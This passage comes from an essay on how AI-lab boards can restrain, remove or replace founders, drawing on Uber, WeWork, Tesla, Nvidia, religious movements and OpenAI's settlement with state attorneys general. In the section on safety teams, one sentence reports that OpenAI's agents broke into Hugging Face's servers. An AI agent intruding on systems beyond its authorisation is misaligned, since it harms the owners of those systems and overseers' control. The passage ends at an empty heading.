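Kalanick went on leave on 13 June 2017, the day Uber published Holder's recommendations. His mother had died in a boating accident a few weeks earlier. On 20 June two partners from Benchmark, a venture capital firm with a seat on the board, went to Chicago and gave him a letter from five large investors demanding that he resign at once. The New York Times reported that the five together held about 40 per cent of the votes.

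That was not enough to remove him, but Uber was losing billions of dollars a year and would have to raise more money. A public fight with its main backers would have frightened off new investors. Kalanick resigned that evening after several hours of argument.

Kalanick kept his seat on the board, his shares and a right to fill other board seats. In August Benchmark sued him, alleging that he had obtained the right to fill three seats by hiding what he knew about the company's problems. In September he filled two of them without consulting the other directors. The dispute lasted until January 2018, seven months after the investors had forced him out of office in a day. It ended when the Japanese company SoftBank led a purchase of Uber shares that valued the company at about $48 billion, down from $68 billion. As part of that deal, Uber abolished the extra votes attached to some shares, and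 Kalanick sold about $1.4 billion of his stock.

Neumann was formally harder to remove, because his shares gave him a majority of WeWork's votes, enough to replace directors who opposed him. In August 2019 the company published a prospectus for a stock-market listing. Investors balked at its losses, the 20 votes attached to each of Neumann's shares, and his private deals with the company, which included renting it buildings he partly owned. SoftBank had valued WeWork at $47 billion in January, but by mid-September bankers were discussing a valuation of less than $15 billion, and the company postponed the listing.

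This left WeWork close to running out of cash, because it had also been counting on a $6 billion bank loan that depended on the listing. SoftBank, its largest outside backer, wanted Neumann to go. He resigned as chief executive on 24 September and gave up most of his extra votes. A month later SoftBank agreed to rescue the company, and as part of the deal Neumann would leave the board. In return, SoftBank offered to buy up to $970 million of his shares, pay him a $185 million consulting fee and lend him about $500 million to repay his banks. WeWork dismissed 2,400 employees that November, and many of the rest held share options that were now worthless. SoftBank later withdrew the offer for the shares, and after lawsuits it bought roughly half as many from him in 2021.

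Employees had reason to resent that package, but it bought back voting power that the board couldn't remove by vote. A company can avoid paying such a price by agreeing in advance what happens to a founder's votes on departure. For example, if the founder's extra votes end when the founder leaves the job, the company has less to buy back.

Investors wanted the founders of Uber and WeWork to leave but wanted OpenAI's to stay, and this probably explains the outcomes better than the number of votes each man had. Directors of an AI lab therefore shouldn't rely on investors to push a founder out. The investors in Uber and WeWork acted when a founder had put the value of their shares at risk, and they would have no such motive if a founder took chances with public safety while revenue was rising. Anthropic has also raised tens of billions of dollars from many investors, so no single backer could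 easily threaten to let it run out of money.

### The "superstar" chief executive

In *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law*, the law professors Hamdani and Kastiel (2023) describe how a chief executive can dominate a board without many votes. They use "superstar" for a leader whom people think uniquely valuable to the company because of vision or some other exceptional quality. Directors give way to such a leader because they, and the shareholders who elect them, think the company would be worth much less without that person, not because the leader has formal influence over who sits on the board. An earlier version, *Superstar CEOs* (Hamdani and Kastiel, 2020), says this power is likely to last only while markets keep believing in the leader.

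This is close to Weber's point that a charismatic leader must keep providing proof, which here is the share price. It fits Neumann well, because he had the same votes in January and September 2019 but lost his job when investors stopped believing in him. It also fits Altman, because Microsoft tried to hire him within three days of his dismissal, a very clear sign of market confidence.

American judges normally defer to the decisions of a company's board. But if a controlling shareholder is on the other side of a deal, the people defending the deal may have to prove that both the process and the price were fair to the company. A shareholder with more than half of the votes is plainly in control. It is harder to say whether someone with far fewer votes can control a board because its directors admire him.

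A court considered this in a case about Elon Musk's pay at the carmaker Tesla in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. In 2018 Tesla's directors and shareholders approved a plan that gave him stock options in twelve portions as the company met market-value and operating targets. McCormick, the judge who heard a shareholder's challenge, called it the largest executive pay award in the history of public markets. In January 2024 she ruled that Musk had controlled Tesla for the purposes of the award, although he held only about 22 per cent of its shares. She described several times he had ignored the board's oversight and quoted Hamdani and Kastiel's definition of a superstar (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). She also found that Tesla had wrongly told shareholders that key directors were independent. Musk failed to prove that the award, then valued at about $56 billion, was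 fair, and she cancelled it.

Shareholders approved the plan again in June 2024, but McCormick declined to restore it. In December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court (2025) reversed her remedy. It reasoned that cancelling the award would have left Musk unpaid for six years of work and could not return both sides to where they started. The court restored the options and awarded $1 in nominal damages to the shareholder who had sued. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk’s Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025) notes that the judges decided the appeal on the narrowest ground and did not rule on whether the plan had been fair. Bell, Kristy and Grasso's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Rescission* says the judges also left open McCormick's findings about control and the directors' independence.

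The appeal did not reject the superstar theory, but Delaware's legislature had already made it much less useful. Since March 2025, a shareholder with less than a third of the votes can't count as controlling a company under the state's corporate law unless he has the right to elect most of the board. Musk, with 22 per cent, would not meet that test today, and nor would Altman, whose influence over OpenAI's directors has never depended on shares. The change made it easier for companies to predict when a court would decide that an admired executive was in control. But control under the law now depends mostly on votes, which excludes the kind of power that Hamdani and Kastiel describe.

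Even at its strongest, the theory would have helped only with deals between a company and its leader, such as pay or the purchase of the leader's other business. It lets a shareholder ask a court to examine what the directors gave away, but not to dismiss a founder whom the directors are too impressed to remove. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Superstar CEOs and the Limits of Fiduciary Law* (2025) predicts that other companies will offer similarly enormous pay packages. In November 2025, after Tesla had moved its incorporation to Texas, its shareholders approved a new plan for Musk worth up to about $1 trillion if he meets every target.

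### A plan for the board

A board should take the steps below in order. The first four are preparation, which a few directors can do quietly over several weeks, and they are worth doing even if the warning proves false.

| Step | What the directors do | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Count the votes | Ask an outside lawyer who can remove the founder and who could then replace the directors | The majority depends on someone who has never said how they would vote |
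| 2. Test the warning | Have the lawyer and a technical expert question the people it names | Nearly every fact comes from one person |
| 3. Find a stand-in | Get a senior colleague's written agreement to run the company and defend the board's decision to staff | The stand-in wants to keep their own part in it secret |
| 4. Protect staff and supplies | Draft guarantees about salaries and share sales, and check which contracts depend on the founder | A buyer can cancel the share sale, or a partner could hire the whole staff |
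| 5. Begin paid leave | Announce the inquiry and an end date, and transfer the founder's authority over releases | The founder is still approving releases or calling witnesses |
| 6. Hear the founder | Provide the allegations in writing and allow time for a reply | The founder first learns the details from a dismissal letter |
| 7. Decide and explain | Vote, then tell staff within the hour what the inquiry found | Executives who support the decision can't explain it to their own teams |
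| 8. Settle the terms | Agree on the founder's board seats, votes, shares and contact with staff | The founder has left the job but can still appoint directors |
| 9. Publish the findings | Release a finding on each main allegation | Readers learn that the board has confidence in someone, but not why |

OpenAI's directors had the votes for step 1. They began step 2, named an interim CEO who would not defend them, and went straight to the vote. Uber's investors did much better until step 8.

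A leak before the leave begins could ruin this order. If the founder finds out early, the directors should move to step 5 the same day with whatever they have prepared, because the founder can use each day of delay to win over staff and partners. The directors should also decide beforehand what would make them reverse their decision. New evidence in the founder's favour would be a good reason. The number of signatures on a letter is not enough by itself, although a board that can't keep enough people to run the company safely may have to compromise.

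Directors may need to act on some dangers before they have finished all nine steps. If the founder of Pellam, the invented lab, were about to release a model that its testers thought could help someone make a weapon, the directors could vote to delay the release and put another executive in charge of it without first deciding whether to dismiss her. That needs much less evidence than a dismissal, and the directors can reverse it the following week if the testers turn out to be wrong.

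## Planning for the founder's departure

A board that is happy with its founder needs somebody ready to take over, because founders fall ill, join governments and sometimes resign without notice. Having a successor also makes a founder easier to restrain, because directors who believe the company could carry on without the founder can refuse a request and accept that the founder may leave over it.

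### Weber on succession

Weber thought that purely personal authority could exist only while a movement was getting started. People who have dropped everything to follow a leader soon need incomes, and they want to know who decides what. Because the leader's gift belongs to the leader alone, everybody needs a new reason to obey a successor when the leader dies or leaves. Weber expected them to find it in custom, legal rules or a mixture of the two.

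Weber traced the pressure for routinization to what people stand to lose. Ordinary followers want the community to continue. The leader's staff want this more strongly, because the community gives them both a calling and a living, and they want their own positions to be secure. They therefore claim offices and incomes and make rules about who may join them. Staff at an AI lab have similar reasons to want an orderly succession, since their shares and their sense of purpose depend on it. They also have reasons to prefer a successor who will let them keep their positions.

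Weber described six ways of finding the next leader. The last column applies Bovens's question of who can demand an explanation and impose consequences.

| Method | Weber's example | What it means for accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Search for someone with the right signs | The Dalai Lama | Rules about the signs limit the searchers, but whoever interprets the signs has great power, especially if the successor is a child |
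| Revelation, by oracle or lot | Leaders of ancient Israel | Nobody answers for a bad choice, because nobody admits to making one |
| Choice by the leader | Early Roman magistrates | The successor owes the post to the predecessor, and criticising the one means criticising the other |
| Choice by the staff | Bishops and elected kings | People who know the candidates choose, but they have their own positions to protect |
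| Heredity | Royal families | The heir may have no gift at all, and nobody can dismiss a bloodline |
| Ritual transfer of an office | The Catholic priesthood | People can remove a bad holder and still respect the office, though the office can also shield a bad holder |

Having the staff choose the successor most resembles a board appointing a chief executive, but Weber warned against treating it as an ordinary election. The electors believe that one candidate is the right one and that their task is to recognise him. They tend to want unanimity, and they see a mistaken choice as a wrong that they must put right. A director who votes against the favourite in such a body seems to be mistaken about who the right candidate is, rather than merely outvoted.

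Transferring an office is the most useful method for a company because it separates the post from the person. But all six methods only determine who succeeds the founder, so a lab could run an exemplary search and still give the successor every power the founder had.

### Eleven gurus

The Hare Krishna movement made roughly this mistake with eleven disciples. A. C. Bhaktivedanta Swami Prabhupada, an Indian teacher, founded the International Society for Krishna Consciousness in New York in 1966. Four years later he set up a Governing Body Commission of senior disciples, and his will of June 1977 made the commission the movement's ultimate managing authority. The next month he named eleven disciples to initiate new members on his behalf, and he died that November.

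The eleven began to act as gurus in their own right and divided the world into zones with one guru each. Some devotees still argue that Prabhupada had authorised them only to officiate in his name. If they are right, the movement mistook delegates for successors, which is easy to do after a founder dies because he can no longer clarify what he meant.

E. Burke Rochford, an American sociologist who began studying the movement in the 1970s, describes what followed in *Hare Krishna in America* (1985) and *Hare Krishna Transformed* (2007). A newcomer became the disciple of whichever guru ran the zone and owed him nearly as much reverence as Prabhupada had received. That personal loyalty determined where recruits and money went. The commission formally outranked the gurus, but they sat on it, so it had to discipline its own most powerful members. In 1980 it suspended some of them and restored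 them within a year.

One guru left after using LSD. Another, Kirtanananda, ran a large community in West Virginia and later went to prison for racketeering. By the end of the 1980s, six of the eleven had resigned or been expelled by the commission.

Prabhupada's eleven successors did not check one another. Each had a monopoly in his own zone, and a disciple who distrusted the local guru could not easily turn to another. The arrangement spread Prabhupada's charisma among more people but left each of them about as free as he had been. Seven co-founders share Anthropic's controlling vote, and their number likewise matters less as a safeguard than whether any of them would vote against Amodei and whether the others would accept it.

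The presidents of North American temples, who managed buildings and budgets but were not gurus, began to organise for reform in the mid-1980s. The commission then abolished the exclusive zones, authorised many more gurus, reduced the ceremony around them and let newcomers choose among them. This spread charisma more widely still, but a guru could now lose followers to a colleague, and the commission could withdraw his authorisation. The reform dealt only with gurus, and a better way of authorising them would not have protected the children who were abused in the movement's boarding schools. Rochford also documented that abuse, which parents and managers had failed to stop for years.

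### A regent and a son

The Tibetan teacher Chögyam Trungpa founded the Buddhist network now called Shambhala. In 1976 he appointed an American student, Thomas Rich, as his regent, under the name Ösel Tendzin. Tendzin took over when Trungpa died in 1987. In December 1988 members learned that Tendzin had HIV and had been having unprotected sex without telling his partners, at least one of whom had caught the virus. The journalist Katy Butler reported in *Encountering the Shadow in Buddhist America* (1990) that Tendzin had believed he had some "extraordinary means of protection", and that directors had known about his infection for more than two years.

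The board asked Tendzin to withdraw, and he refused. His claim to lead rested on Trungpa having chosen him, so a student who wanted him gone had to accept that Trungpa had chosen badly. Tendzin went into retreat on the advice of a senior Tibetan lama, and died in 1990.

Leadership then passed to Trungpa's eldest son, later known as Sakyong Mipham. In 2018 a former member's campaign published women's accounts of sexual misconduct by Mipham. He apologised to women who felt he had harmed them, denied assaulting anyone and stepped back from his duties. The governing council resigned. He had appointed its members, so they were poorly placed to judge him.

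Shambhala tried two of Weber's methods for choosing a successor, but changing the method did not help because neither successor answered to people who could remove him. The San Francisco Zen Center changed both how it chose abbots and the office itself, by limiting their terms. Two movements are too few to show that changing the office explains the difference, and both began with teachers whose students expected to obey them completely. But they do show that a founder's personal choice can make a successor harder to remove. An AI founder who recommends a successor should therefore be only one of several advisers, and the directors should record reasons for the appointment that would still hold if they later lost faith in the founder.

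### Founders who leave companies

Company founders often lose the top job. *Founder-CEO Succession and the Paradox of Entrepreneurial Success* (2003), by the entrepreneurship scholar Noam Wasserman, followed 202 internet companies and found that founders became more likely to lose the job after succeeding at it. Once the product was finished, the company needed sales and management more than invention, and each large round of funding gave investors more power to insist on a new leader. Wasserman's *The Founder's Dilemma* (2008), which drew on 212 American start-ups, reported that half of the founders were no longer chief executive after three years and that fewer than a quarter led their companies to a stock-market listing.

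AI founders have mostly escaped this pattern. Amodei raised tens of billions of dollars for Anthropic and was still its chief executive when it went public. Competition among investors probably explains much of the difference, since founders of the leading labs can turn down investors who want a say in who runs the company. The routine replacement of founders that Wasserman observed is therefore not a reliable check at these labs.

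It is harder to tell whether replacing a founder is good for the company. Wasserman's *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (2017) covered 6,130 American start-ups and recorded whether the founders were still chief executive and whether they still controlled the board. Each was associated with a valuation 17 to 22 per cent lower. But founders may keep control by raising less money, which would also keep the company small.

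In *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (2018), Michael Ewens and Matt Marx examined whether replacing a founder causes a start-up to do better or worse. In their raw data, start-ups that replaced a founder did worse, as one would expect if boards act mostly when a company is in trouble. To isolate the effect of replacement, they used changes that 14 American states made between 1995 and 2016 to the law on non-compete agreements, which stop executives from moving to rivals. These changes made outside managers easier or harder to hire, regardless of how any one start-up was doing. When Ewens and Marx looked only at the replacements explained by these changes, they found that replacing founders improved performance. The method assumes that the laws affected start-ups mainly through the supply of managers, but they may also have affected how easily a start-up kept its engineers.

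This doesn't contradict Fahlenbrach's results, because his sample left out founders whom investors had forced out early. For a lab director, the start-up studies mainly weaken the claim that a technology company cannot survive its founder's departure. Like his study, they measure financial performance, not safety.

Many companies soften the change by keeping the old leader as chair. In *When the Former CEO Stays on as Board Chair* (2012), Timothy Quigley and Donald Hambrick examined 181 successions at high-technology companies. When the predecessor stayed as chair, the new chief executive changed the strategy less and the company's results moved less in either direction, with large improvements especially rare. A founder who had been strict about safety could use the position to restrain a hasty successor. But if the founder had made a habit of waiving tests, a successor who wanted to end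 the practice would have to persuade the founder.

### Nvidia's eleven days

In November 2026 the board of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI labs use, had to manage at very short notice without Jensen Huang, a founder and the company's only chief executive in 33 years. On 8 November Nvidia announced that independent directors would investigate reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted him, and said the board had confidence in him. Huang had admitted an affair with a Chinese businesswoman whom the press described as a suspected spy. The US Justice Department had reached no conclusion about her.

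Four days later, Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director with immediate effect. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer since 2013, became interim chief executive and kept her existing job. Harvey Jones became the board's first chair, and the directors began searching for a successor inside and outside the company.

The board had someone who could run Nvidia immediately, but no long-term successor. Tully (2026), in *Nvidia had no succession plan when Jensen Huang quit*, reported that Huang had 60 direct reports and no clear heir. Having that many direct reports keeps a chief executive well informed, but it gives few of them experience of running a large part of the company. Huang had also given the directors little reason to hurry. When asked about successors, he sounded confident of staying for another 20 years, according to Natti (2026), in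 *CEO succession*. Marketplace's *Nvidia did not have a succession plan. Why?* (2026) partly blamed boards that defer to founders. Jo-Ellen Pozner of Santa Clara University told the programme that people think such a leader "can't be touched".

Kress was a better stand-in than this suggests. Reuters' *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress Named Interim CEO After Challenging Huang* (2026) reported that she had questioned some of Huang's bets, and that Nvidia had eventually cut its proposed support for an OpenAI data centre from $250 billion to $120 billion. On 17 November she presented record quarterly revenue of about $116 billion and forecast $130 billion for the next quarter. Huang was still in charge when Nvidia earned the record revenue, so it isn't much evidence of her ability, but the forecast suggests that customers weren't leaving.

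That morning Huang had offered to come back. *Nvidia rejects Jensen Huang's offer to return as CEO* (Condon and Chan, 2026) reported that Jones told investors the board had unanimously accepted his resignation, did not intend to reinstate him and would not rush the choice of a permanent successor. None of the eight analysts on the call asked about Huang by name, according to *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback* (Hanson). Meanwhile, current and former staff, investors and Elon Musk signed a petition for his return.

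Six days later the board reinstated him, again unanimously. Nvidia said that the directors had met Huang several times and were satisfied with his candour, and that input from senior US officials had convinced them his return posed no risk to national security. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) reports that President Trump was blunter, telling CNBC, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do." The shares opened 33 per cent higher at $165.57, which implies that they had closed at about $125 the previous Friday, roughly half of October's record of $239.24. Losing Huang did not cause all of that fall, because investigations into whether Nvidia's chips had reached China also weighed on the price.

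The directors may have made the right choice. They had talked to Huang and could see that staff and shareholders wanted him, and the attorney general had told the president that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct. But the directors reinstated Huang before their investigation had finished, and the board that will receive its findings has already declared "every confidence" in him. One governance expert told CBS News that the decision showed a "lack of courage".

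Petrone argued in *Jensen Huang was gone for 11 days. That was Nvidia’s succession test* (2026) that a chief executive "nobody can replace is a CEO nobody can refuse". Naming an heir might not have been enough to withstand combined pressure from a president and the share price, but it would have let the directors compare Huang with a particular person rather than a vacancy. OpenAI's board had left itself in a similar position in 2023, when it assumed that the company's reputation would attract a good replacement for Altman, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (中国企业家杂志, 2026), a Chinese magazine's account of a book by the journalist Karen Hao.

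Nvidia kept some of the changes it made while Huang was away. Jones remains chair, and a standing committee of the board now oversees national security and export controls. The company is also hiring a chief compliance officer who will report to a committee of directors. All of these would bind Huang's successor as well as Huang, so they are a small case of routinization during his restoration.

### What a board can arrange beforehand

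The easiest precaution is to name an emergency successor. The directors choose someone who agrees in writing to run the company for a few months, and they review the choice every year. They should also choose a second person, because the first may leave with the founder. The board may prefer to keep the names private, since announcing them can start a contest for the founder's favour, but it should publish the limits on an interim leader's powers. It can test the plan by having the founder take two weeks off without a phone while the stand-in makes every decision. The board will then find out which decisions only the founder knows how to make.

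If a founder's appointment has a fixed term of, say, five years, the founder leaves the post when it ends unless the board votes to renew. Under an ordinary contract, the founder stays until somebody proposes a dismissal, which is an open act of disloyalty. A renewal vote lets a hesitant director ask for conditions without starting a revolt, though a board of admirers will still renew every time. The founder may also lose authority in the final year, or rush a project to finish it before the vote, so the directors should decide at least six months before the term ends.

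A separate chair lets someone other than the founder set the board's agenda and call a meeting about the founder. Nvidia had to create the post on the day it lost its chief executive. The chair should not be a relative of the founder. Quigley and Hambrick's results are also a reason to be cautious about giving the post to a founder who is stepping down.

The expiry of a founder's extra votes matters most after the founder has left the job, because a former chief executive who still controls the shareholder vote can replace the directors who chose the successor. Robert Jackson, then a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in a 2018 speech that votes without an end date create "corporate royalty", because a founder can pass them to children who have never run anything. His staff found that, seven or more years after listing, companies whose extra votes never expired traded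 at a marked discount to companies whose extra votes did. The discount doesn't prove that expiry raises value, because companies that accept an expiry date may be better run in other ways.

Moving decisions into written rules takes the longest and does the most to limit disruption when the founder leaves. The board lists the decisions that now depend on the founder's judgement. For the dangerous ones, it writes down the standard, the person who applies it and the body that can grant exceptions. Releases and safety waivers should come first. If the founder can suspend these rules, a successor will inherit that power.

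A board should decide which of these things to ask for first based on its bargaining power. Founders will seldom object to naming an emergency successor. Few will give up votes once they have them, so investors need to ask for those votes to expire before they invest or before the company lists. Directors who have missed that chance can still achieve a good deal with written rules, which require the founder to give up much less.

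### What the labs have disclosed

None of the leading labs has told the public in any detail what would happen if its leader left tomorrow. Outsiders can infer some of the answer from who holds which job and from what has happened at these companies before.

| Lab | What is public | What outsiders don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The board chooses the chief executive. Daniela Amodei chairs it and runs much of the daily business. | Whether she is the emergency successor, and who would lead the board if she were |
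| OpenAI | The board chooses the chief executive, and the chair is someone other than Altman. | Whom the board would appoint, and whether that person has agreed to serve |
| Meta | Zuckerberg is both chair and chief executive, and his votes don't depend on his job. | Whom he has designated to receive his shares |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Gwynne Shotwell has long run the rocket company's operations as its president. | Who would take over the AI lab |
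| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's management can appoint a new head. | Whether it has anyone in mind |
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever became chief executive in 2025 when Daniel Gross left for Meta. | Who would follow Sutskever |
| Thinking Machines | The company replaced its chief technology officer at once when he left in January 2026. | Who would follow Mira Murati |

Anthropic's Daniela Amodei is the most obvious stand-in, but also the most awkward. She knows the company as well as anyone, and staff would probably accept her. However, her appointment would keep the job in the founder's family, and the directors would need a new chair on the same day. If her brother had left because of a dispute about his conduct, they would need someone else. The founders would also keep control after he left, because their special share expires only after most of the seven have gone.

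OpenAI's board has had more reason than any other to prepare, and it may well have an unpublished plan. Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen in 2025 that it would be "shame on me" if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive. Weber's list doesn't include that kind of succession. The directors would still have to say who could question such a system's decisions and who could switch it off, and they would be relying on the company that built it for the answer.

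Facebook, as Meta was then called, was unusually frank in its 2012 prospectus, warning investors that if Zuckerberg controlled the company when he died, control might pass to a successor he had designated. Designation by the leader is Weber's third method of succession. Larry Page and Sergey Brin stepped back from running Alphabet in December 2019, when Sundar Pichai replaced Page as chief executive, but they kept their majority of the votes. The handover was calm, partly because Pichai already ran Google and partly because the founders supported him, but they could still reverse it.

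A board can reassure people without naming its emergency successor. It could state that it has one, that the person has agreed to serve, and when the directors last reviewed the choice. A prospective director can ask to see the succession document before joining.

### A day's notice

Joan Tierney, the founder of the fictional AI lab Pellam, calls her board chair on a Monday evening. She needs an operation the next morning and can't say when, or whether, she will return to work. Pellam plans to release a new model in nine days.

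The board meets by video at eight. Two years earlier, it chose Colin Marsh, the head of operations, as emergency successor, and he signed a two-page agreement. The agreement appoints him for up to 120 days and lets him do most of what Tierney did, but he may not buy another company, dismiss the head of model testing or waive a safety rule. The last limit matters because Marsh would like the job permanently, which gives him a strong reason to launch on time and show that nothing has slowed down.

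On Tuesday at nine, Marsh and the chair speak to the staff together. They explain as much of what has happened as Tierney has agreed to make public, and who will make which decisions. By noon the lawyers have found fourteen approvals that only Tierney could give, nine of which the plan covers. The board decides to refuse the other five until it has assigned them to somebody, although the delay annoys the sales department for about a week.

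One of the nine is the model's release. Outside testers have had the model for eleven days, and Pellam's rules require four weeks. Tierney would probably have granted a waiver. Marsh can't, so he asks the board. The head of model testing tells the directors that the remaining tests include those of whether the model will help with weapons, and they refuse the waiver. Pellam launches when the four weeks are up, eight days later than planned and after a rival has launched.

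The lawyers also find that Tierney's brother, a dentist, could replace the whole board, which nobody had planned for. Before her operation, Tierney signed a power of attorney that lets him vote her shares. She owns 12 per cent of Pellam's shares, but each of hers carries ten votes and the others carry one, so he can cast about 58 per cent of the votes. He doesn't want to replace the board, but a large investor who wants an earlier launch has already invited him to lunch.

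If the charter had reduced Tierney's shares to one vote each whenever she stopped running the company, her brother would have had 12 per cent of the votes and the investor would have had little reason to buy him a meal. The board can't make that change now without his votes, but it can ask him to sign an agreement not to vote on directors until Tierney has recovered or the board has appointed a permanent successor. He signs it on Thursday, with some relief.

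Ten weeks later Tierney is well and wants her job back. The directors are glad, and they have kept a list of what went better and worse without her. Research slowed and two senior scientists nearly left, but the release process improved. The directors vote to reappoint her for five years with her old authority over research, while the board keeps decisions on waivers.

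## Enforcement from outside the company

The board of Pellam, the invented lab, can keep control of safety waivers only as long as its directors are willing to refuse one to Tierney. If they admire her too much to do that, the refusal has to come from somebody whose job and standing don't depend on her, such as a state attorney general.

However, outsiders usually know much less than insiders and may have to rely on the leader's followers for facts, as the Charity Commission did with Rigpa in 1994. They also have their own loyalties, as Nvidia's directors found when senior US officials backed Huang's return. Their ability to hold a founder to account is therefore limited by the facts they can get without the founder's help and the penalties they can impose.

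### The attorneys general and OpenAI

OpenAI began as a charity, which gives the attorneys general of Delaware and California a power over it that they don't have over Anthropic or Meta. In Delaware, where OpenAI incorporated in 2015, the attorney general represents the people a charity is supposed to benefit. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so in theory Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, was representing everyone. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets in his state.

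In 2024 OpenAI planned a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review that October and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. OpenAI changed the plan after she and California Attorney General Rob Bonta pressed it to, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object to the new version in return for a list of commitments from OpenAI.

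OpenAI's most important commitments protect the Safety and Security Committee, a small group of the nonprofit's directors, and its power to order safeguards or halt a release. In its memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI also agreed to a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the commercial company's actions on safety. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, must stay off the commercial company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

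When the commercial directors decide a question of safety or security themselves, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A director who votes for an expensive delay therefore has a good legal answer to investors who complain.

OpenAI also had a year to make sure that at least one nonprofit director besides Kolter stayed off the commercial board. On 9 September 2026, with less than two months left, it announced that Paul Christiano would join the nonprofit's board and the safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) gave rough personal estimates of the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI, putting it at about 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three. He did not think that the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk acceptable. He said that his joining was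 neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

The two officials have less power over a release than the committee does. Bonta's office can meet senior managers every quarter and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year. OpenAI must give him 21 days' notice before it sells control of the company, changes its mission, weakens the nonprofit's right to appoint directors or moves its headquarters out of California. He can hire experts to review most such changes at the nonprofit's expense. If OpenAI broke a commitment, he could sue it in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no fine, so he would probably ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply. He can insist that the committee keeps its power to halt a model, but the memorandum doesn't let him halt one himself.

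Bonta's office also stated that it was relying solely on information and assurances from OpenAI, although its agreement not to object depends on OpenAI having left out nothing important. Even officials who owe Altman nothing may hesitate to drive his company away, because California benefits from its presence. The memorandum credits OpenAI with thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefit to the state, and OpenAI agreed to keep its headquarters there.

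### Whether overlapping boards defeat the purpose

When the officials announced the deal, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaigners' review of the agreement's first year, found that nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sat on the commercial board. They included David Vélez and Robin Vince, two finance executives who joined both boards in July 2026. The campaigners concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not the intent.

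Replacing the commercial company's directors takes six of eleven votes, so Christiano and Kolter would need the support of four of the other nine directors, who sit on both boards. The memorandum's remedy for this conflict is annual training for directors with both roles, which the commercial company's own chief compliance officer helps to provide.

Ellen Aprill answered the critics by telling Stokel-Walker that the earlier proposals were worse. Delaware's account of the original plan supports her. But improving on a plan with no oversight is a low standard, and her reply doesn't address the objection about the two boards.

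The overlap most weakens the nonprofit's power to replace directors. It matters less for stopping a release, because the committee can do that without a vote of the full board. The committee needs enough staff to know when to act, and the campaigners report doubts about whether it has them. If it is short of staff, the nonprofit can get more, because the memorandum requires the commercial company to lend the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and lets the nonprofit's board settle any disagreement about what those are.

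The conditions preserve the committee but not the teams it depends on for information. By the campaigners' count, OpenAI dissolved four safety teams in about two years, including its Preparedness team shortly before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. The memorandum requires an annual public report on the mission, but not a record of the committee's decisions. Publishing how many releases the committee had delayed or changed would reveal few secrets and would help outsiders judge whether it ever objects to a release.

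### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk's lawsuit revealed far more about OpenAI's leaders than the attorneys general had published, but it led to no penalty for them. Musk had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In 2024 he sued, claiming that Altman and Greg Brockman had breached a charitable trust, a binding duty to use assets for a charitable purpose, and unjustly enriched themselves as OpenAI became a business. He accused Microsoft of helping them.

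Musk asked for $150 billion in damages to be given to charity, an end to the for-profit structure, and Altman's removal from the board. OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever. It said that Musk, who by then owned a rival lab, had sued because he couldn't control OpenAI.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had missed a three-year deadline for suing. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. Because a late claim fails even if it is true, the court never decided whether Altman and Brockman's dealings with Musk had created a charitable trust, or whether they had breached one. Altman won the case, but the verdict does not show whether he did what Musk alleged.

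Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the judge saw "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding and had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot. Appeal courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and even a successful appeal would revive the claims without proving them.

The trial still left a public record, including sworn testimony about the events of 2023. Court filings showed that Altman held stakes worth more than $2 billion in companies that dealt with OpenAI. The *OpenAI Report Card* describes a $20 billion contract with one of them, the chipmaker Cerebras, and reports that Altman, Brockman and Adam D'Angelo, the director who stayed on after Altman's return, all held Cerebras shares. The contract may have been good for OpenAI, but the board needed people with no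 stake in Cerebras to judge that. A House committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI lists its shares.

Few people could have brought such a case. Most employees and members of the public have no legal right to enforce a charity's purpose, and hardly anyone can pay for a three-week trial. Musk could, but he was also a competitor, which made it easy for Altman's supporters to discount the evidence that came out. A donor or early investor with similar doubts should see a lawyer soon, because the time limit for suing can start when they could have discovered the problem, even if they hadn't.

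### The Federal Trade Commission

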